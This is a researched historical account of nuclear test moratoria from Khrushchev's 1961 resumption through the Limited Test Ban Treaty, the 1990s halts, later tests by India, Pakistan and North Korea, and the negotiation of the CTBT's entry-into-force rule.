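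In *Nuclear Test*, a statement to parliament, Australian prime minister Menzies (1961) concluded that Soviet participation in the talks had "for some time been a sham". His conclusion is fair for July and August. British and American negotiators offered further concessions on 28 and 30 August, including that half of each inspection team would come from uncommitted countries, but the Soviet government had long since decided to resume testing. His conclusion is less clearly true of the spring, when an honest fear of inspectors could explain the same behaviour.

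The United States was also moving towards new tests. In May Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that they would make American weapons cheaper and more effective. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent need for them, but at the end of July Kennedy ordered preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962". Early in August he told his National Security Council that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. *For British eyes only*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to the British defence ministry, later said Britain had not realised how far the weapon experts of both superpowers were using the moratorium to plan their largest test programmes. The United States might well have resumed testing first if Khrushchev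 had waited until 1962.

### What Khrushchev told Nehru

Nehru came to the Kremlin on 6 September with a letter from 25 leaders of non-aligned countries, who had just met in Belgrade. He told Khrushchev that the new tests were a blow to people around the world who had thought testing was over, partly because Khrushchev had encouraged them to think so. Khrushchev replied that the West had answered his proposal for a German peace treaty with threats of war, so he had to either capitulate or show his strength. He called the resumption of testing "a decision made under duress", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). He added that the Soviet Union had tested far less than its opponents, and that it was odd to appeal to him and not to the French, who had no plans to stop.

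Khrushchev said more when he and Nehru met again the next day. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) records his argument that a test ban would work like a "sleeping pill", because the public would relax while the factories went on making bombs. He said that other countries would develop weapons too, and that the existing nuclear powers would have no good answer when asked why they should not. He also complained that the United States had "announced a mobilization" in response to his treaty proposal.

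The American mobilisation came too late to explain Khrushchev's decision. The Presidium had decided at least three weeks before 26 July, when he told McCloy that people expected Kennedy to announce a mobilisation. There was some Western pressure earlier. Khrushchev told Chen Yi that Western newspapers were threatening a mobilisation and that France was moving a division from Algeria to Europe. But he did not sound under duress. He put the risk of war at about five percent, mocked the French division and said of the German crisis that "we caused it".

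Khrushchev's complaint about France was also a weak explanation. France exploded its first device in the Sahara in February 1960, two more that year and a fourth in April 1961. A month after the first test, the Soviet Union was still willing to accept Eisenhower's proposal for a partial ban, with conditions. Soviet negotiators did not raise the French tests in Geneva until March 1961. On 15 May they threatened to resume testing if France continued, but France then stopped for the rest of the summer. The American delegate Charles Stelle pointed this out on 9 September, according to a chronology put online by ICAAD, a human-rights group. Khrushchev did have a point about the moratorium's design, since three countries had stopped testing and a fourth, allied to two of them, had not.

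The most believable part of his account is that the Soviet Union was behind. On 8 September, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations told an American counterpart that his country had conducted 70 tests and the United States more than a hundred (the American figure was nearer 200), and that a 100-megaton bomb would save scarce nuclear material. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, also thought the Soviets wanted more sophisticated warheads that needed less material. These motives would have existed without the Berlin crisis, though the crisis made the timing more attractive.

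### From the announcement to the 50-megaton bomb

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the decision at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August, which was already 31 August in Moscow. American intelligence had found out in advance, so officials had begun drafting a reply, which the White House released at about 9 p.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Kennedy also called his chief negotiator home from Geneva.

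The first explosion followed on 1 September, in the air over Kazakhstan. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once, but the Americans badly overestimated its size. Analysts guessed a yield of about 150 kilotons, and within days officials were using a figure of 100. Later catalogues list it at 16 kilotons.

The Soviet Union carried out 57 tests before the end of 1961. One bomb yielded about 50 megatons, and the combined yield was well over that. Khrushchev was inconsistent about how large the tests would be. On 6 September he told Nehru to expect several bombs of "several dozen megatons". On 7 September he said that the largest would be 20 megatons, and that no aircraft could drop a bomb that size and escape. In October he announced a 50-megaton test to a Communist Party congress. The State Department told its diplomats to denounce the test as "nuclear blackmail", but to word their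 criticism carefully so that the United States could still test in the atmosphere later. The UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to go ahead.

On the morning of 30 October, a bomber took off for the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya with a device the size of a small school bus under its belly (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The device exploded 4,000 metres up, and the cloud rose 64 kilometres. Sakharov had helped to develop the bomb, which is usually called the Tsar Bomba. Its designers had surrounded it with lead instead of uranium, which would have undergone fission and added to the blast. Time reported in early 1962 that the bomb had yielded nearly 60 megatons and could have exceeded 100 with uranium.

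A bomb this size had little obvious military use, but Edward Teller and other advisers to the US Air Force said that it had "reawakened interest in high-yield testing" and suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Nothing seems to have come of that idea.

### The Western response

On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. They were willing to rely on the long-range detection equipment they already had, so they did not ask for inspectors or control posts. The offer was open until 9 September. The Soviet Union tested again on 4 and 5 September, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume "in the laboratory and underground with no fall-out". Khrushchev complained to Nehru, correctly, that Kennedy had not waited for his answer. The offer stayed open, however, and Khrushchev rejected it on 9 September. The Geneva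 conference adjourned indefinitely the same day.

Kennedy was not sure he had been right to resume testing. "What choice did we have?" he asked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times." He had wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, so that nobody would think the United States weak. But the Atomic Energy Commission could not prepare a large test in time, and the one it carried out in Nevada on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

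Kennedy took much longer to approve atmospheric tests. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Lyman Lemnitzer, recommended them on 29 September, according to the U.S. State Department's *September 1961*, a list of documents from that month. In October Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, advised Kennedy to approve them while the Soviets were still testing, because the outcry would be worse later. Kennedy authorised only preparations. He announced the test series on 2 March 1962, and in April he and Macmillan tried one last time to get the Soviets to accept international verification. On 18 April he gave the final order for tests to start a week later, though he still worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada.

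The Americans needed a place for the largest explosions, because their old Pacific test sites were small and close to inhabited islands. Britain let them use Christmas Island, and in exchange British scientists could test underground in Nevada. Drawing on the archives, Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (2026) found that the British government was very reluctant to return to testing, and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. Ministers found it convenient to cite technical necessity, but their real need was to support the United States. British weapon scientists were also working hard on ways to verify a ban.

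Macmillan called testing "so sophisticated and so barbarous" and literally prayed for a ban, according to Moore's earlier conference talk, *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*. At Bermuda in December 1961 he urged Kennedy to appeal to Khrushchev personally. Kennedy declined because he thought an appeal would limit his freedom to make nuclear advances the United States needed. Yet on 1 August, before the Soviet announcement, Macmillan had refused a member of parliament's request to rule out British tests for the next 12 months, as Hansard's *HC Deb 01 August 1961* (1961) records.

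### What the Soviets gained

Hans Bethe, the physicist who had argued for a ban in 1958, led the scientists who assessed the Soviet tests using airborne fallout samples, seismic records, and measurements of heat, light and sound. *The Atom*, Time's report on the meeting where Kennedy discussed the results, described "giant strides" in large thermonuclear weapons. The Soviets were getting much more energy from each pound of bomb, had built a better fission trigger and were making progress on weapons to shoot down missiles. Kennedy asked his gloomy advisers what they had expected "after all of the Soviet shots". By February 1962, Time was reporting that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in some areas.

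*Time* was describing a secret report at second hand, and the declassified documents are less alarming. At Bermuda, British and American experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, but thought the Soviets could take it within two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. In April 1962 a group of government analysts judged a decisive Soviet breakthrough unlikely. They concluded that a missile defence might protect a few places such as Moscow, and that the United States could fool it with decoys. That summer McNamara told Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably still favour the United States, because it was ahead in small, powerful warheads.

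The tests had therefore given the Soviet Union better warheads, especially for their weight, without putting it ahead overall. Sakharov seems to have been wrong that they would achieve little technically, but he was right that they would damage international security, since the United States soon resumed atmospheric testing. The two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

### Was it a breach?

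The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had never signed a moratorium agreement, so whether the Soviet Union broke a commitment by resuming tests depends on two statements from 1959. In August, the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. In December, the United States announced that it was free to resume.

The case for a breach is that the Soviet Union resumed testing while the condition in its promise still held, since neither the United States nor Britain had resumed weapon tests by August 1961. Declaring a right to test did not count as resuming tests. Menzies called the Soviet statement a "solemn promise" and said that events had shown what such assurances were worth. The wording of the promise supports him on 1961, although he was a committed ally of the United States and overstated the case elsewhere by calling the Soviet tests of November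 1958 a "flagrant breach of faith".

It can also be argued that the Soviet Union broke no commitment by resuming. The United States had given up its own commitment not to test 20 months earlier, so it had little ground to complain. It had promised only to give notice before testing, and the Soviet Union also gave notice, though only about a day. France, also a Western power, had already tested four times, which arguably released the Soviet Union from its pledge not to resume unless the Western powers did. But this last argument counts a country outside the Geneva talks among the "Western powers" and ignores the word "resume", since France had never tested before 1960.

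The secret American hydronuclear experiments would have given Moscow a stronger argument, because they meant the United States had resumed testing first by today's zero-yield standard. But no government had agreed to that standard in 1961, and nobody in Moscow seems to have known about the experiments, so they could not have prompted the Soviet decision to resume.

On balance, the Soviet Union broke its own promise but not an agreement with the United States. The promise might have been legally binding under the principle that the International Court of Justice applied to France in 1974, though no court ever considered the question. Khrushchev's conduct was worse than the promise's wording suggests, because he let McCloy believe that the Soviet Union would test only if the United States tested first.

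### Kennedy's lesson

In his speech of 2 March 1962, Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He cited the secret Soviet preparations and the advantage Moscow had gained from a long series of tests. A few weeks earlier, he had said that a treaty would also need inspections for signs of test preparations.

That extra demand dealt with what had gone wrong. The Geneva negotiators had spent three years working out how to catch hidden explosions, and the Soviet Union had then tested openly, with an announcement. Seismic stations and visits to the sites of suspicious tremors could have reassured each side that the other was not cheating, but they could not have stopped either side from breaking its promise once it had decided to leave. They might not even have given much warning, because scientists can design bombs and plan tests inside ordinary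 laboratories.

The slow American response was also partly a choice. The United States carried out a small underground test only ten days after Kennedy ordered it, but he waited more than seven months to test in the atmosphere, for political as well as technical reasons. A country worried that a rival might suddenly resume testing could keep its own test site ready. The United States could do this without Soviet agreement, though it would cost money and might make Moscow suspicious in turn.

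Kennedy's new rule soon affected the talks. In November 1961 the Soviets had proposed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space, plus an indefinite moratorium on underground tests, all without inspections. The Americans and British rejected it early in 1962, and in August they offered a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a treaty that left out underground tests altogether. Khrushchev rejected both.

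### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

Khrushchev changed his mind about a partial ban in the late spring of 1963. He and Kennedy had exchanged secret messages after the missile crisis, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, also suspected that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was openly quarrelling with Moscow and would refuse to sign. Sakharov had been urging Soviet leaders to accept a partial ban. The American Institute of Physics credits him with persuading them, and he probably helped, but Khrushchev had these other reasons too.

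Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, went to Moscow in July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman still began by saying that Kennedy wanted a complete ban, and suggested that scientists from both sides meet to discuss how to identify underground explosions. Disagreement over how to do this had blocked a treaty for almost five years. The negotiators left it unresolved and finished the text of the limited treaty by the end of the month. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

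The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans tests in the air, in space and under water, as well as any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It does not provide for inspectors, because each side could watch for the banned tests from outside the other's territory. Kennedy and Macmillan had been willing to rely on such monitoring in their offer of September 1961.

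The treaty also restricted the weapons laboratories much less than a complete ban would have. McNamara had pointed out in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the White House continued nuclear testing and improved its equipment for monitoring the Soviets. Once they no longer opposed it, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

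The treaty worked well as a public health measure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended most of the fallout. Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. Estimates of the harm from fallout vary widely. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively put the deaths in the United States at more than 11,000. France and China, which never signed, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until the mid-1970s and China until 1980.

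The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Some of Kennedy's advisers had doubted that it would keep other countries from getting the bomb, since a newcomer could test underground, but thought it "worth a try". China, which had not signed, exploded its first device in the open air in October 1964. For the countries that had signed, underground tests were more expensive but drew far less public anger, because people could no longer see the clouds or measure the fallout in their milk. The three original signatories routinely tested underground for more than a quarter of a century.

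## How did the nuclear powers stop testing in the 1990s?

The five recognised nuclear powers each stopped underground testing for their own reasons, without a treaty requiring them to. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Britain stopped mainly because it had nowhere to test. The Soviet Union had already tried to start a shared halt in 1985 by suspending its own tests first, but the attempt failed.

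### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised not to test until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped. The United States did not stop, but in January 1986 he extended the moratorium by three months. In March he dropped the end date and said the Soviet Union would not test "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion". He was replying to six heads of government, including those of India and Sweden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The White House responded that it would need to test again "in the near future".

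The United States conducted a nuclear test in April 1986, and the Soviet government declared its own moratorium over, calling the American conduct an "open challenge" to the whole world (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*). But no Soviet test followed. Later that month a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and in May Gorbachev used a televised speech about the accident to renew the moratorium until 6 August. On 18 August he extended it to 1 January 1987 and challenged President Ronald Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986).

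Reagan's administration argued that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, and that it could not yet verify a ban. It also had some reason to distrust the timing of the Soviet halt. NATO officials believed that Moscow had finished testing the warheads for two new missiles, the SS-24 and the SS-25, just before the halt began. Moscow had timed its March 1958 halt in much the same way.

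American government analysts thought Gorbachev's August extension of the testing halt was mainly for show. FBIS Trends (1986), a bulletin on foreign broadcasts, described it as aimed at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. They were probably right about the audience, but the halt also held back Soviet weapons development. Gorbachev himself argued that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without tests, and for a year and a half only his own laboratories had to stop testing.

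The moratorium also brought American seismologists to the Soviet Union. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July an American team was recording in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site. A few privately arranged stations could not show that a whole treaty was verifiable, and they had no Soviet tests to record while the moratorium lasted. But the scientists could measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which outsiders had previously had to estimate. The project also weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow the kind of foreign monitoring inside the country that Khrushchev had feared.

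By December 1986 the Soviet leadership had given up waiting for Reagan to join its halt in testing. Under a draft resolution of 8 December (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986), the defence ministry and a state commission were to propose tests for 1987 within a week, and the party's Propaganda Department was to support the decision in the media at home and abroad. The government then announced that it would resume testing after the first American explosion of 1987 (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviet N-tests to resume*, 1986). A White House spokesman called this irrelevant to American policy. The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February, almost 19 months after Gorbachev's halt began.

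In 1961 Khrushchev prepared his tests in secret and then resumed testing before the United States did. Gorbachev's government also prepared tests in advance, but it publicly stated its condition for resuming and waited until the Americans met it. The moratorium failed because Reagan's officials valued their own tests more than stopping Soviet ones.

### Moscow and Paris stop

Protest did much to bring about the next Soviet halt. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk, and the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a mass movement to close the site. The government cancelled many of the tests it had planned for that year and carried out its last test at Semipalatinsk in October. It tested once more at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, on 24 October 1990.

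Kazakhstan's president closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991, shortly after a failed coup badly weakened the Soviet government. On 5 October Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium. By then the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year, so he was giving up less than he had with his 1985 moratorium. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, kept the moratorium and later extended it.

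France had last tested in July 1991. In April 1992 President François Mitterrand's government suspended testing for the rest of the year and urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. This pause was also easy to reverse, since it was a presidential policy and Mitterrand's term would end in 1995.

In the United States, the pressure to stop testing came from Congress. Large majorities from both parties wanted to answer the Soviet moratorium with an American one, despite President George H. W. Bush's objections, according to *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* (Kimball, 2024). They attached restrictions on testing to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992, with an election a month away, but made clear that he disagreed with the testing provisions.

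The last American test, code-named Divider, had taken place in Nevada on 23 September, as The Nevada Independent recounts. Congress finished work on the bill the next day.

### The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment

The restrictions are named after senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell, and form section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992).

Clause (a) uses Congress's control of money to bar the government from spending funds from any Act on a nuclear test unless the rest of the section permits it. Clause (b) forbids all underground tests from 1 October 1992 to 30 June 1993.

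Under clause (c) the government could start testing again in July 1993, but only after the president had sent Congress a report and waited 90 days. Congress could use that time to pass a resolution of disapproval. Clause (d) sets out what the report had to contain. The president had to provide a schedule for resuming test talks with Russia, a plan for a comprehensive ban by 30 September 1996, and a list of the warheads that would remain in the stockpile and their safety features. The president also had to list the tests needed to make those warheads safer, up to five for each report and 15 altogether. The first report would cover the 15 months to September 1994 and each later one a single fiscal year, which left three periods before testing had to end:

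3 periods × 5 tests = 15 tests

Clause (e) limited the purposes of the tests. With two exceptions, the laboratories could explode only devices fitted with modern safety features. In each period, they could test one other weapon for reliability if the president certified that this was vital to national security and Congress did not object within 60 days. The president could also let Britain conduct one test in each period, which would count as one of the five American tests.

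Clause (f) sets the final cut-off, banning underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

Clause (g) excludes long congressional recesses from the waiting periods. The last clause, (h), lists the three safety features that count as modern: explosives that are hard to set off by accident, plutonium cores that resist fire, and electrical systems that prevent an unintended detonation.

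The amendment was a compromise between people who wanted to stop testing immediately and people who wanted to fix warheads first. It allowed the laboratories a limited number of tests for a stated purpose and set an end date for testing. But the exception in clause (f) was very broad. A test by any country, friendly or hostile, would end the prohibition, and nothing in the clause would restore it. India tested on 11 May 1998, less than 20 months after the cut-off.

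The law also left some doubt about what counted as a test. Lawyers at the Department of Energy argued that it did not cover experiments yielding less than four pounds of TNT. Otherwise, they said, a foreign experiment yielding a thousandth of a pound would free the United States to test weapons of any size, which Congress could not have intended. In *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, Cochran and Paine (1995) replied that the text has no minimum yield, and that it would be just as absurd for a foreign explosion of five pounds to lift the prohibition. Cochran and Paine's reading of the text is better, but the lawyers had found a flaw in the law, which did not name anyone to decide whether a foreign test had happened, or how large it had to be.

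Most of section 507 expired when its deadlines passed. Clause (f) survives almost word for word in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), a section Congress placed in a new part of the code on 18 December 2025. It still prohibits US tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tests after that date, so on a plain reading the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea have already lifted the prohibition. The U.S. Code section also forbids spending money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere, with no exception for foreign tests.

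### Fifteen tests that nobody used

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 and could have asked for all 15 tests. In July he announced that the United States would not test before October 1994, as long as no other country did. China tested on 5 October 1993, which released Clinton from the commitment, but he kept to it and later extended it.

Clinton kept the option of resuming tests. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 1993 directive, still unpublished, continued the moratorium but told the Department of Energy to maintain its ability to test. According to Cochran and Paine, the government set aside $196 million for this in the fiscal year that began in October 1994, enough to be ready for a small programme within six months. For the following year it requested $182 million and extended the time allowed to get ready to three years.

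These decisions also ended British testing. Britain had no test site of its own and had carried out its underground tests in Nevada since 1962, under the exchange for Christmas Island. Its last test there was in November 1991. In October 1992 John Major's government told parliament that it preferred to keep testing at a minimum level, which for Britain meant less than once a year (Hansard, 1992). Days later Baroness Trumpington, speaking for the government, said that Britain "does not intend to declare a moratorium" but could not practicably test while the United States was unable to (Hansard, 1992).

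Lord Jenkins of Putney pressed the government to admit that the Americans had forced its decision. The government replied that it had no plans to look for a test site outside Nevada (Hansard, 1992). The American law would have allowed Britain up to three more tests, but Clinton's moratorium closed the Nevada site to British tests too. A country with its own test site might have continued testing.

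### China and France

China never joined the testing pause of the early 1990s. Its October 1993 test ended just over a year in which no country had tested, and it tested six more times by 29 July 1996. It then declared a moratorium, starting the next day. China was preparing for the test ban that countries were negotiating in Geneva. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), both China and France said they needed some final tests to collect enough data to stop for good.

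Japan, then a major donor to China, froze most of its grant aid in August 1995 but continued its much larger loans. China finished its tests anyway. Russia and the United States did not resume testing, although each could have cited China's tests as a reason to do so.

France provoked far more anger. Jacques Chirac succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995 and announced the next month that France would carry out up to eight tests in French Polynesia and then stop permanently. French scientists wanted to check a new submarine warhead and gather data for computer simulations. The first explosion came on 5 September 1995. Rioters in Tahiti set fire to part of the airport, New Zealand and Chile recalled their ambassadors, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine.

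New Zealand also went back to the International Court of Justice, which had held in 1974 that France's public statements about atmospheric testing were binding. The court dismissed the request because its earlier judgment did not cover underground tests. France's 1992 pause therefore proved a weaker commitment than its 1970s promise, although France had made both publicly.

Chirac ended the series after six tests, the last on 27 January 1996. The protests may have persuaded him to stop early, but by then the scientists also had much of the data they had wanted. France later dismantled its test site in Polynesia, so it would find a return to testing harder than the United States, Russia or China would. No other country resumed because of the French series. (Peace and Health Blog dates the French halt to 1992, which leaves these six tests out.)

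### India and Pakistan

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. This is the only clear case since the early 1990s of one country's tests prompting another's. Pakistan had prepared a site years before and could test within weeks. Its leaders faced strong public pressure to do so, although Clinton had urged them not to. The five recognised nuclear powers did not resume testing, even though India's tests had lifted the legal prohibition on American ones.

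India declared a moratorium within weeks of its tests, and Pakistan did so in June. At Lahore in February 1999, each promised to keep its moratorium unless "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. This exception is almost the same as the withdrawal clause of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which neither country has signed, but the promises provided for no inspectors and no notice period.

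The UN Security Council condemned the tests and demanded that both countries stop. American law required Clinton to cut off aid, arms sales and government credit, and Japan suspended new loans. The penalties hurt Pakistan more because it depended heavily on foreign lenders. But the United States began to waive its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the 9/11 attacks.

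India eventually gained from its restraint. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to sell it reactors and fuel, and they noted its voluntary moratorium when they made this exception. A new Indian test would put that trade at risk. This gives India a more concrete reason not to test than the 1998 sanctions did, although it came ten years later.

### North Korea

North Korea is the only country known to have tested in this century. It first tested on 9 October 2006, then again in 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and on 3 September 2017. The last test was by far the largest. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) puts its yield at 100 to 250 kilotons in *북한 풍계리 핵실험→단층 영향→강화된 지진으로 이어져*, and reports on a study that found earthquake activity has since increased on two faults near the site.

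The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first test and tightened them after each later one. By the end of 2017 they covered most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. China and Russia voted for them. The sanctions were much harsher than those India or Pakistan had faced, but North Korea kept testing for 11 years. They may have done more to warn other countries than to restrain North Korea.

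Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear tests in April 2018, before his first summit with Donald Trump, and his government blew up tunnels at the test site in front of foreign journalists. At the start of 2020 he said he no longer felt bound by the halt. He has not tested since, but he has not renewed the promise. In September 2026 North Korea rejected an international call to stop testing as a "grave political provocation", according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026).

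None of North Korea's six tests led another country to resume testing. South Korea and Japan had no nuclear weapons to test, and the United States responded with sanctions, military exercises and, eventually, talks.

### How long the halts have lasted

All five recognised nuclear powers have had declared moratoria since they signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, as Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes. The time since each country's last acknowledged test is longer in several cases:

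| Country | Last acknowledged test | Time since, in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 24 October 1990 | 36 years 1 month |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | 35 years |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | 34 years 2 months |
| France | 27 January 1996 | 30 years 10 months |
| China | 29 July 1996 | 30 years 4 months |
| India | 13 May 1998 | 28 years 6 months |
| Pakistan | 30 May 1998 | 28 years 6 months |
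| North Korea | 3 September 2017 | 9 years 3 months |

The worldwide halt dates only from North Korea's last test, but it is the longest since testing began in 1945. In January 2026 it passed the previous record of 8 years and 4 months, between Pakistan's last test and North Korea's first. If China secretly tested in June 2020, as the United States alleges, the time since the last test falls to about six and a half years for both China and the world.

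The first moratorium, among the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, lasted 2 years and 10 months, from November 1958 to September 1961. The same three, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, have now all refrained from testing for about 12 times as long. During the first moratorium, testing stopped worldwide for only 15 months, until France exploded its first device in February 1960. The three powers did not resume testing then, just as the five did not after India's tests in 1998. The first moratorium ended when one of its members resumed testing, which none of the five has openly done since 1996.

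## Why has the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty never entered into force?

The CTBT will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and nine of them have not. In the summer of 1996 the negotiators knew that at least one of the 44, India, meant to stay out. They adopted the rule anyway because Britain, Russia and China insisted on it and the talks were running out of time. The rule is only part of the explanation, because the nine include the United States, Russia and China, and a test ban without them would have been much weaker.

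### What the treaty bans

Article I of the treaty, in the text that Justice Canada publishes, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" cover so-called peaceful explosions, which engineers once proposed for digging canals and freeing natural gas. China wanted these to stay legal, but in June 1996 it settled for a clause that lets a later review conference reconsider, by consensus, whether to allow them.

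The treaty sets no yield below which tests are allowed. The five nuclear powers spent 1994 and much of 1995 trying to write in exceptions for themselves. Britain and France wanted to permit safety tests "in exceptional circumstances", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that reported on the talks. The five also discussed yield limits for very small tests, but the Americans had in mind the equivalent of about four pounds of TNT and the French hundreds of tons. States without nuclear weapons disliked allowing any explosions.

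France backed a zero-yield ban in August 1995, the month Clinton proposed it, and Russia had accepted it by June 1996. With no exceptions left, any yield limit in the text would have implied that smaller explosions were legal. The State Department later said that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably have caused problems. But the lack of a definition left room for the dispute over hydronuclear experiments.

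### Who wanted the rule of 44

The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that then had 38 members and decided everything by consensus. The fullest account is by Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, who reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned for a test ban. Governments proposed many entry rules, and most of the simple ones would have brought the treaty into force long ago:

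| Proposed condition | Main backers | Would the treaty be in force now? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 ratifications | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 | Australia, Indonesia | Yes |
| Any 65 | India, in August 1996 | Yes |
| 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers | Sweden | No |
| Every state with nuclear reactors or nuclear research | Russia, later Britain and France | No |
| A fixed list or, after five years, any 75 | The chairman, in June 1996 | Probably, since 2002 |
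| 44 named states | Final text | No |

Britain, Russia and China wanted a strict entry-into-force rule that would bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states with nuclear capabilities outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China did not want India to catch up while its own testing stopped. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, which it might not do without India. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, thought a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then strongly dislike being the only one outside the treaty. Egypt also favoured a strict rule because of Israel, and Pakistan did because of India.

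The United States preferred a looser rule for entry into force, but it held that all five recognised nuclear powers had to ratify. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking". Even that condition would not have been met, because only Britain and France now count as ratifiers among the five. The negotiators needed a rule that would eventually let the treaty enter into force without any particular country's ratification.

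Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, proposed something close to such a rule, but too late. His first full draft, on 28 May, required ratification by the 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder. Russia promptly declared it final, and India withdrew its stations from the planned network. On 20 June Ramaker suggested the fallback of 75 ratifications, with a conference if any ratifying state objected. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest, but China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it.

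A bad-tempered evening meeting on 26 June ended most hope of a compromise. Weston reportedly told the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony. President Clinton then raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major, and the British government told Weston to be more flexible, but the instruction arrived too late to make a difference. On 28 June Ramaker issued a text with the list of 44 states that belonged to the newly enlarged Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors.

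Johnson doubts that Russia and China would have refused to sign without the strict rule. China's ambassador called inspections a make-or-break issue but never said the same of the rule. A former American official also recalled a memo in which Russia suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states could conclude the treaty among themselves if the Geneva negotiations failed. This is one person's recollection, and Ramaker knew nothing of the memo. He had been told that Russia and China would reject any draft without a strict rule, and it was reasonable for him to believe this.

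### India's veto and the detour through New York

India had two main objections, according to *History of the Treaty*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by a fixed date, and India considered its rule for entering into force unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. Ghose also complained that the treaty banned only explosions, so countries with plenty of test data could keep improving their weapons by computer.

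India's complaint about coercion was legally weak. Ramaker stated for the record that the rule left every state free to decide whether to sign and did not provide for UN sanctions. The complaint was stronger politically, because the rule would leave India to blame for blocking a popular treaty. In 1999 the Indian magazine Frontline attributed the rule to "backroom manoeuvres".

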